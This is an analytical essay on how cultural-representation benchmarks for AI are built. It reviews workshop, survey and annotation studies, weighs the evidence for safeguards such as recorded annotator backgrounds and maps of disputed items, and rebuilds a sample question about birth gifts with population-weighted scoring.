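Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, worked with 11 people in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Each participant wrote prompts for an image generator, such as one for Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore, and commented on the results alone. Groups then met for about four hours to discuss the images. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined, and afterwards sorted the participants' judgments into five qualities:

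| Quality | What people asked | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Does a real object look as it should? | The generator got Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower wrong |
| Missingness | Is something expected absent? | No beaches or railway stations in pictures of Sri Lanka |
| Specificity | Does this belong to us or to somebody else? | Clothes in a Pakistani scene looked Arab |
| Coherence | Do the parts belong together? | Tamil clothes and Chinese-looking lanterns at Sinhalese new year |
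| Connotation | What does the picture suggest about us? | Every Pakistani man had a beard |

Standard scoring suits only incorrectness, because a picture of the Lotus Tower can be compared with the real one. Missingness often can't be judged from a single output. One picture of Sri Lanka without a beach is fine, as is one mention of seblak, but 40 such pictures are odd.

Participants in the discussions also disagreed in ways that a vote would have hidden. One Pakistani participant defended pictures of women in traditional dress because they represent the culture "as opposed to a small minority of women". Another replied that one picture in four could show a woman from a modern society. A participant from Kashmir pointed out that adding women in hijabs may count as diversity in the West, but in Kashmir it just shows the majority again.

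Thirty-seven people are too few to show how common any of these views is, and Qadri and colleagues don't claim that their findings generalize. But a few people are enough to disprove a claim of uniformity. In the Pakistani workshop, one person described celebrating Nauroz with egg-breaking contests, another with music and sports, and a third had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. A question about how Pakistanis celebrate Nauroz therefore can't have a single gold answer. Claims about frequency need a survey. One Indian participant said that they don't see village women cover their heads nowadays, but a test maker should survey how common head covering is before marking a model down for mentioning headscarves.

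The study also didn't score the same images with a standard benchmark, so we don't know whether thick evaluation would rank image generators differently.

### Survey answers from nine countries

*Cultural Authenticity* (van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compared models with far more people by using an existing survey that asked respondents which artifacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. A language model sorted the answers from nine countries into 11 facets, such as cuisine and architecture. The researchers then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku 85 prompts about each country, running each prompt five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the facets mentioned in every reply, including its own.

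Averaged across the countries, architecture and physical spaces made up 45% of the labels on people's answers, and cuisine made up 7%. The models' answers were spread much more evenly across categories. The models' errors also correlated with one another at about 0.97. The researchers conclude that the models share a tourist's view of culture and that switching between them barely helps.

Much of this comes from the counting method, which counts a facet once per reply, however much space the reply gives it. A long reply that touches on all 11 facets gives each 9%, even if most of the text is about temples. For architecture to reach 45%, every reply would have to mention it and the average reply could mention only about two facets. People's answers are often that short (one Brazilian wrote only "accents"), but chatbots' descriptions of a country rarely are.

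The correlation of 0.97 is also less impressive because all three models' errors are calculated by subtracting the same human shares from each model's own. Those human shares vary a lot because the one for architecture is so high. If the models had nothing in common except nearly even shares, with random differences of about two percentage points, their errors would still correlate at roughly 0.97.

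The labels oversimplify the answers. One Indian respondent named the Ram temple in Ayodhya and Krishna's birthplace in Mathura, and the model labelled the answer "Architecture/Physical Spaces". Hindus and Muslims have long disputed both sites, and the respondent was probably not thinking mainly of architecture. A German respondent's answer, "Berlin wall", got the same label. The researchers checked 258 labelled answers and found the labels 97% accurate, but such a check would count "architecture" as an accurate label for the Berlin Wall.

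Van Liemt and colleagues call their baseline bottom-up, and the survey question was open-ended. But the 11 facets came from an existing taxonomy, and each country gets one set of averages. The original answers are probably more useful than the scores. A fairer comparison would ask the models the survey question, limit their answers to a sentence or two, and compare the answers by region or religion as well as by country.

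### Pressure on annotators

Most paid annotators have less freedom than these participants. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at image-labelling companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and did 24 interviews there and at other firms. In Sofia, refugees and migrants from the Middle East outlined damage in photographs of cars for a Spanish client. Their supervisor didn't know why the client wanted the outlines. When annotators interpreted the damage differently, the company held "alignment meetings", which its founder considered important for "the standardization of everyone's understanding".

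Alignment meetings make sense for dents, since an insurer needs one definition of a dent, but holding one about birth gifts would remove the differences a cultural benchmark is supposed to measure.

In Buenos Aires, where annotators earned $1.70 an hour, a team had to invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station. They were soon arguing about whether an SUV is a car and worrying about what the client expected. One reviewer said they weren't used to this kind of ambiguity. People who have spent years following a client's definitions may need practice before they can tell a test maker that its question is bad.

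Researchers also push for agreement in annotation, sometimes in their own projects. One of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had looked for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Her team labeled longer passages to raise agreement, but a remark that a lawyer repeated three times then counted only once. Three of the ten interviewees said they needed a single gold label even for items they believed were truly ambiguous. Harvey and colleagues also cite a study of managers who treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators.

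These interviews show how such pressure works but not how often it occurs. Miceli and colleagues chose companies with clear hierarchies and vulnerable workers partly because they expected power to be easier to see there. All of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees held research roles in North America. None of this work examined cultural benchmarks, though the incentive to agree is much the same there.

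### Which safeguards have evidence

AlKhamissi and colleagues end their critique by recommending that researchers involve social scientists at every stage, have cultural insiders help write scenarios, treat the nation as one layer of identity among several, and let annotators explain themselves and dissent. They also want benchmarks to map disputes and combine all four framings of culture. They don't test these changes, but other researchers have tried some of them or similar ones.

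| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Social scientists as co-designers | Recommended only |
| Community choice of topics | In use, but without a direct test |
| Recorded backgrounds | Tested, mostly on offensive language in North America |
| Groups within or across nations | Tested on Indian customs and offensive comments, with mixed results |
| Written reasons | Tried as a way to find mistakes, on 500 items unrelated to culture |
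| A "people here disagree" option | Recommended only |
| Published individual answers | Later researchers have used them to find hidden splits |
| Maps of disputed items | Recommended only |
| Review by the people represented | In use, but without a test of whether scores improve |

None of this evidence shows that a safeguard leads to models that treat people better.

### Choosing topics

Before anyone collects answers, a social scientist on the team may notice that a question treats a birth and a naming ceremony as one occasion. Local partners, including two university researchers with long experience of marginalised communities, advised Qadri and colleagues on which social differences mattered in each country. Hinduism, for example, is a minority religion in Pakistan but not in India. Such help mainly requires salaries and time. A cheap way to test its value would be to have two teams,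 one with an anthropologist, write questions on the same topics, and ask local people to rate the questions without knowing which team wrote them.

Letting a community choose the topics helps avoid testing something nobody there needs. Oh and colleagues cite judging the sentiment of beer reviews, a standard exercise that is of little use where alcohol is prohibited. Polishing English written by non-native speakers matters to millions of people, but evaluations often overlook it.

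Critics cite the case of SEACrowd, a hub for data in Southeast Asian languages. AlKhamissi and colleagues praise it for having more than 400 contributors from the region. That number is impressive, but it doesn't show who chose the topics, or whether people outside universities and technology companies had any say. Letting contributors choose topics freely also requires some oversight. SimpleQA, for example, has 117 questions about the founding of Colombian towns.

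In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, nine Portuguese undergraduates wrote questions about Portuguese culture under detailed guidelines that left "culture" undefined, and a separate team checked their work. Each question had to be about something that anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal would know. It also had to sound natural in conversation, avoid naming the country, have a different answer in Brazil or Angola, and ideally be one that ChatGPT got wrong.

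The researchers compared the resulting 327 questions with 232 in the style of BLEND. Gervásio is a version of Llama with extra training in Portuguese, so the two models should score differently on a test of Portuguese culture. Each model answered the questions as written, then again after an instruction to assume the context of Portuguese culture.

| Model | New questions | New questions, told to assume Portugal | BLEND-style questions | BLEND-style, told to assume Portugal |
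|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8% | 60.9% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| Llama 70B | 25.7% | 63.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8% | 77.7% | 55.2% | 54.7% |

Gervásio's and Llama's scores differ by 14 points on the new questions and by less than two on the BLEND-style ones, which the researchers take as support for their guidelines. But when both models are told that the questions are about Portugal, Llama scores slightly higher. The new test therefore mostly measures whether a model defaults to Portugal when no country is given, rather than how much it knows about Portugal. That is worth measuring, because people in Lisbon don't begin their questions with "in Portugal". But Brazil has about 20 times as many people, so defaulting to Brazil is reasonable, even if the spelling offers a clue. The gap also depends on model size, since the 8-billion-parameter versions of Gervásio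 and Llama differed by only 1.5 points.

The guidelines avoid clichés partly by avoiding questions about customs. Each question must have only one possible answer, which rules out a question about the main form of public transport in large cities and would also rule out the gift question. Their examples of good questions include the year of the republican revolution and the name of the first king, which are hard to distinguish from the encyclopedic facts that the paper criticises in other benchmarks.

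### Knowing who answered

A record of annotators' backgrounds lets others check whose answers a benchmark reflects. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025), a test of conversational style, used Prolific's nationality filter, then asked people to describe their background in their own words and name the culture they knew best. Their answers can show, for example, that someone the filter counts as Turkish considers Kurdish culture their own. *Jury Duty* (2026), a study of model judges, recruited people by the culture they identified with, their fluency, and at least ten hours a week on that country's social media, rather than by nationality. It found its ten annotators through university groups and limited them to ages 24 to 30 to avoid generational differences. The age limit excluded older people, however well they knew customs such as what to bring to a newborn, and the other recruitment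 methods would probably have excluded many of them too.

Collecting these details threatens privacy. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of whether replies are safe and culturally appropriate, sent some of its annotators a voluntary, anonymous survey after the work, and only some responded. This design protects the annotators well, but nobody can link their answers to their ratings, so the survey can't show whether older Singaporeans judged differently from younger ones.

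A form may also fail to record an annotator's relevant experience. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada to rate the harm in short posts about immigration, religion or gender. Among those who rated the posts about religion, Prolific's filters classed 12 as having no relevant personal experience, but five of the 12 said they had some.

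The study's main experiment tested whether reminding people of their experience changes their ratings. Before rating any posts, 60 of the participants read about a contested situation, such as a town meeting on housing for migrants, and discussed it with a chatbot for about five turns. A model then turned the conversation into a first-person story about the participant's own experience, which they could reread while rating. The other 44 rated the posts without these steps. Everyone gave written reasons for their ratings.

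People who had talked to the chatbot disagreed with one another more than those who had not. The spread of their ratings averaged 2.05 bits per post, compared with 1.88 for the other group, where 2.32 would be an even spread over all five ratings. The difference in group size accounts for only about 0.02 of the gap. They also rated the posts as more harmful, at 3.12 out of 5 compared with 2.78. In a sample of written reasons, 51% of theirs drew on the writer's own position, such as a personal experience or membership of a group, compared with 21% in the other group.

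More disagreement isn't necessarily better. The researchers used artificial posts designed to divide people. The chatbot may also have steered its users, and Munir and colleagues admit that the story may reflect the model's version of a person's life. The sessions were emotionally demanding, and several participants disclosed discrimination or insecure immigration status. The added expense was small, with a median session of 51 minutes instead of 44. For a question about gifts, a short conversation about the last birth in the family might prompt people to remember what they did instead of repeating the supposed custom, but nobody has tried it.

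The comparisons of annotators gave only mixed support for finer groupings, which also leave fewer people in each group. AlKhamissi and colleagues add that a test could compare settings as well as places, for example how people use "freedom" or "kinship" in law, religion, activism and everyday talk.

### Recording reasons and disputes

Written reasons can reveal whether someone misread the question, as those in the VariErr dataset did. Munir and colleagues' experiment can't show whether asking for reasons changes people's answers, because both groups had to give reasons. Reading the reasons is also a lot of work. If 100 people each write 50 words about each of 150 questions, somebody has to read 750,000 words. A model could sort them, but this can lose information, as the labelling of the Berlin Wall shows.

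A cheaper safeguard is to let annotators tick "people here disagree". The closest existing option is the ambiguous "not applicable" mark in *The GaoYao Benchmark*. The new option should be a separate question so that annotators still give their own answer. Some will tick it to avoid thinking, and others will leave it blank because they fear losing pay. A test maker could measure both effects by offering the option to a random half of the panel and promising half of those people that their answer won't affect their pay.

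Publishing each person's answers lets others find splits that the original researchers missed. This is how the two opposing views of hot and cold medicines in Guatemala were discovered, decades after Weller's interviews. Thellmann and colleagues release three annotations for each of their 500 questions, under 15 pseudonymous codes. However, published test questions can end up in the training data of the models under test. The Portuguese team therefore keeps its questions off the open web and provides them to people who justify their request, which seems a reasonable compromise for individual answers too.

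A map of disputed items would list the questions on which people differ, who gives which answer, and why. AlKhamissi and colleagues' main precedent is a map of how scientific communities argue about algorithms, which is quite different from a cultural benchmark, but the idea needs little new technology. An entry for the Ayodhya temple could note that people named it as an important part of their culture and that others see it as a symbol of their exclusion. Deciding who writes the entry would be harder, because people may also disagree about how to describe the dispute.

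Finally, the people a benchmark represents can review its items and the models' replies. The Korean survey of stereotypes did this for items, and Qadri and colleagues' workshops did it for images. In *The GaoYao Benchmark*, reviewers flag doubtful answers, and the annotator can revise them or justify keeping them. This helps when the reviewer knows less about the custom than the annotator does. Test makers should be careful with satisfaction scores, however, because a model could get lower marks in Japan than in the United States for equally good replies. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of the scale while Americans readily gave high scores.

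### The gift question, rebuilt

In the invented country described earlier, 40% of people live in cities. When a child is born, 70% of city dwellers give sweets rather than clothes, compared with 20% of villagers. A typical benchmark would record one gift for everybody.

Under the safeguards, the team consults local people before writing a question. An anthropologist and a local organiser meet a dozen people from cities and villages, including a midwife and a shopkeeper who sells baby clothes. Suppose the group thinks gifts for a new baby are worth testing, but says that neighbours and grandparents bring different gifts and that the naming ceremony has its own. The team then decides to ask about what neighbours bring when they visit after the birth.

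It recruits 50 people in cities and 50 in villages, through clinics and markets as well as online, and interviews them in their own languages. Everyone gets the same pay, whatever they answer. The interviewer asks:

1. When you last visited a neighbour's newborn, what did you bring, if anything?
2. What would most people around you expect a neighbour to bring?
3. Do people around you disagree about this?
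4. Why did you answer as you did?

"Nothing" and "I don't know" are valid answers to the first two questions. Four people's reasons show that they were thinking of the naming ceremony, so the interviewer asks them again. In the end, 35 of the 50 city residents and 10 of the 50 villagers expect sweets, and the rest expect clothes. Pooling the answers would put sweets at 45%, but that overrepresents city residents, who are half the panel but only 40% of the population. Weighting the two groups by population puts sweets at 40%.

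The benchmark stores both distributions and has no gold answer. If 28 city residents but only six villagers say that people disagree, the map marks the question as disputed in cities. The published file lists each person's answers under a random code, with no personal details except a broad age band and whether they live in a city or a village.

The test maker asks each model what share of neighbours would bring each gift, once for a city and once for a village, and measures how far its answers are from people's. Zero is a perfect match. The national column averages a model's two answers, weighted by population.

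| Model's answer | Distance, whole country | Distance, cities | Distance, villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes 100%, everywhere | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Clothes 60%, sweets 40%, everywhere | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Sweets 65% in cities and 25% in villages | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The second model matches the country as a whole perfectly but is wrong about both halves. The third is as close as this panel can measure, because sampling error alone would typically put a perfect model about 0.05 away from a sample of 50 people.

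The models also answer an ordinary request: "My neighbour has just had a baby. What should I take?" City residents and villagers review 20 replies from each model, using Qadri and colleagues' five qualities. They might accept clothes as a suggestion but object to three replies that describe clothes as what "simple village people" give. That is a fault of connotation, which a list of gifts would not reveal. The report for the second model would then list distances of 0.30 in cities and 0.20 in villages, along with reviewers' objections to three of the 20 replies.

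### Objections

These methods cost more than hiring five people online, mainly because of fieldworkers, translation and the time needed to read people's reasons, rather than annotators' pay. All of INDICA's answers, from 25 people, cost between $2,800 and $9,200. At the same rate, 100 people would have cost $11,200 to $36,800, which is little for OpenAI but a lot for a university in Addis Ababa. A small team could save money by using these methods only for questions on which the first few people disagree.

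Participation can also be for show. A company could invite a dozen villagers, ignore what they say and still publicize their involvement. Zahra and colleagues treat participation by the affected communities as a requirement for validity, but a single meeting could technically satisfy it. It would help to give participants the right to reject questions, and to publish what they asked for and what the team changed. I know of no evidence that this prevents tokenism, but it makes tokenism easier to spot.

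Re-identification is a serious risk even without names. Suppose the file for a panel of 100 lists sex, four age bands, five religions and ten districts. That makes 400 combinations, and if people were spread evenly over them, about 78% of the panel would be the only person with their combination. A neighbour who knew that someone had taken part could look up their answers. If the file listed only sex, two age bands and city or village, there would be eight combinations, and almost nobody would be the only person with theirs. Written reasons need checking separately, because "I am the only midwife in our village" identifies a person whatever the other columns contain. In a country that punishes people for their religion or sexuality, it may be safest to publish only totals for questions on those subjects, or not to ask them.

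A community's own elites may speak for everyone else. One of Qadri and colleagues' Pakistani participants expected officials and ambassadors to want flattering images, but preferred images that kept the stray cats and electricity poles. People who can spend four hours in a workshop aren't typical either, and the researchers found these participants through local institutions and the partners' professional contacts. Confident speakers can also sway a group. Qadri and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting everyone's comments before the discussion. A test maker could go further by using the private answers as the data and the discussion only to interpret them.

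The last objection is that nobody will use a benchmark that produces several numbers and a list of complaints, because developers compare dozens of models and need one number to rank them. The rebuilt question can supply one, but the ranking depends on which number is used. The model that gives the same answer everywhere ranks first on distance for the whole country, with a score of 0. But when models are ranked by distance for the group each serves worst, it scores 0.30 and falls behind the model that distinguishes cities from villages, which scores 0.05.
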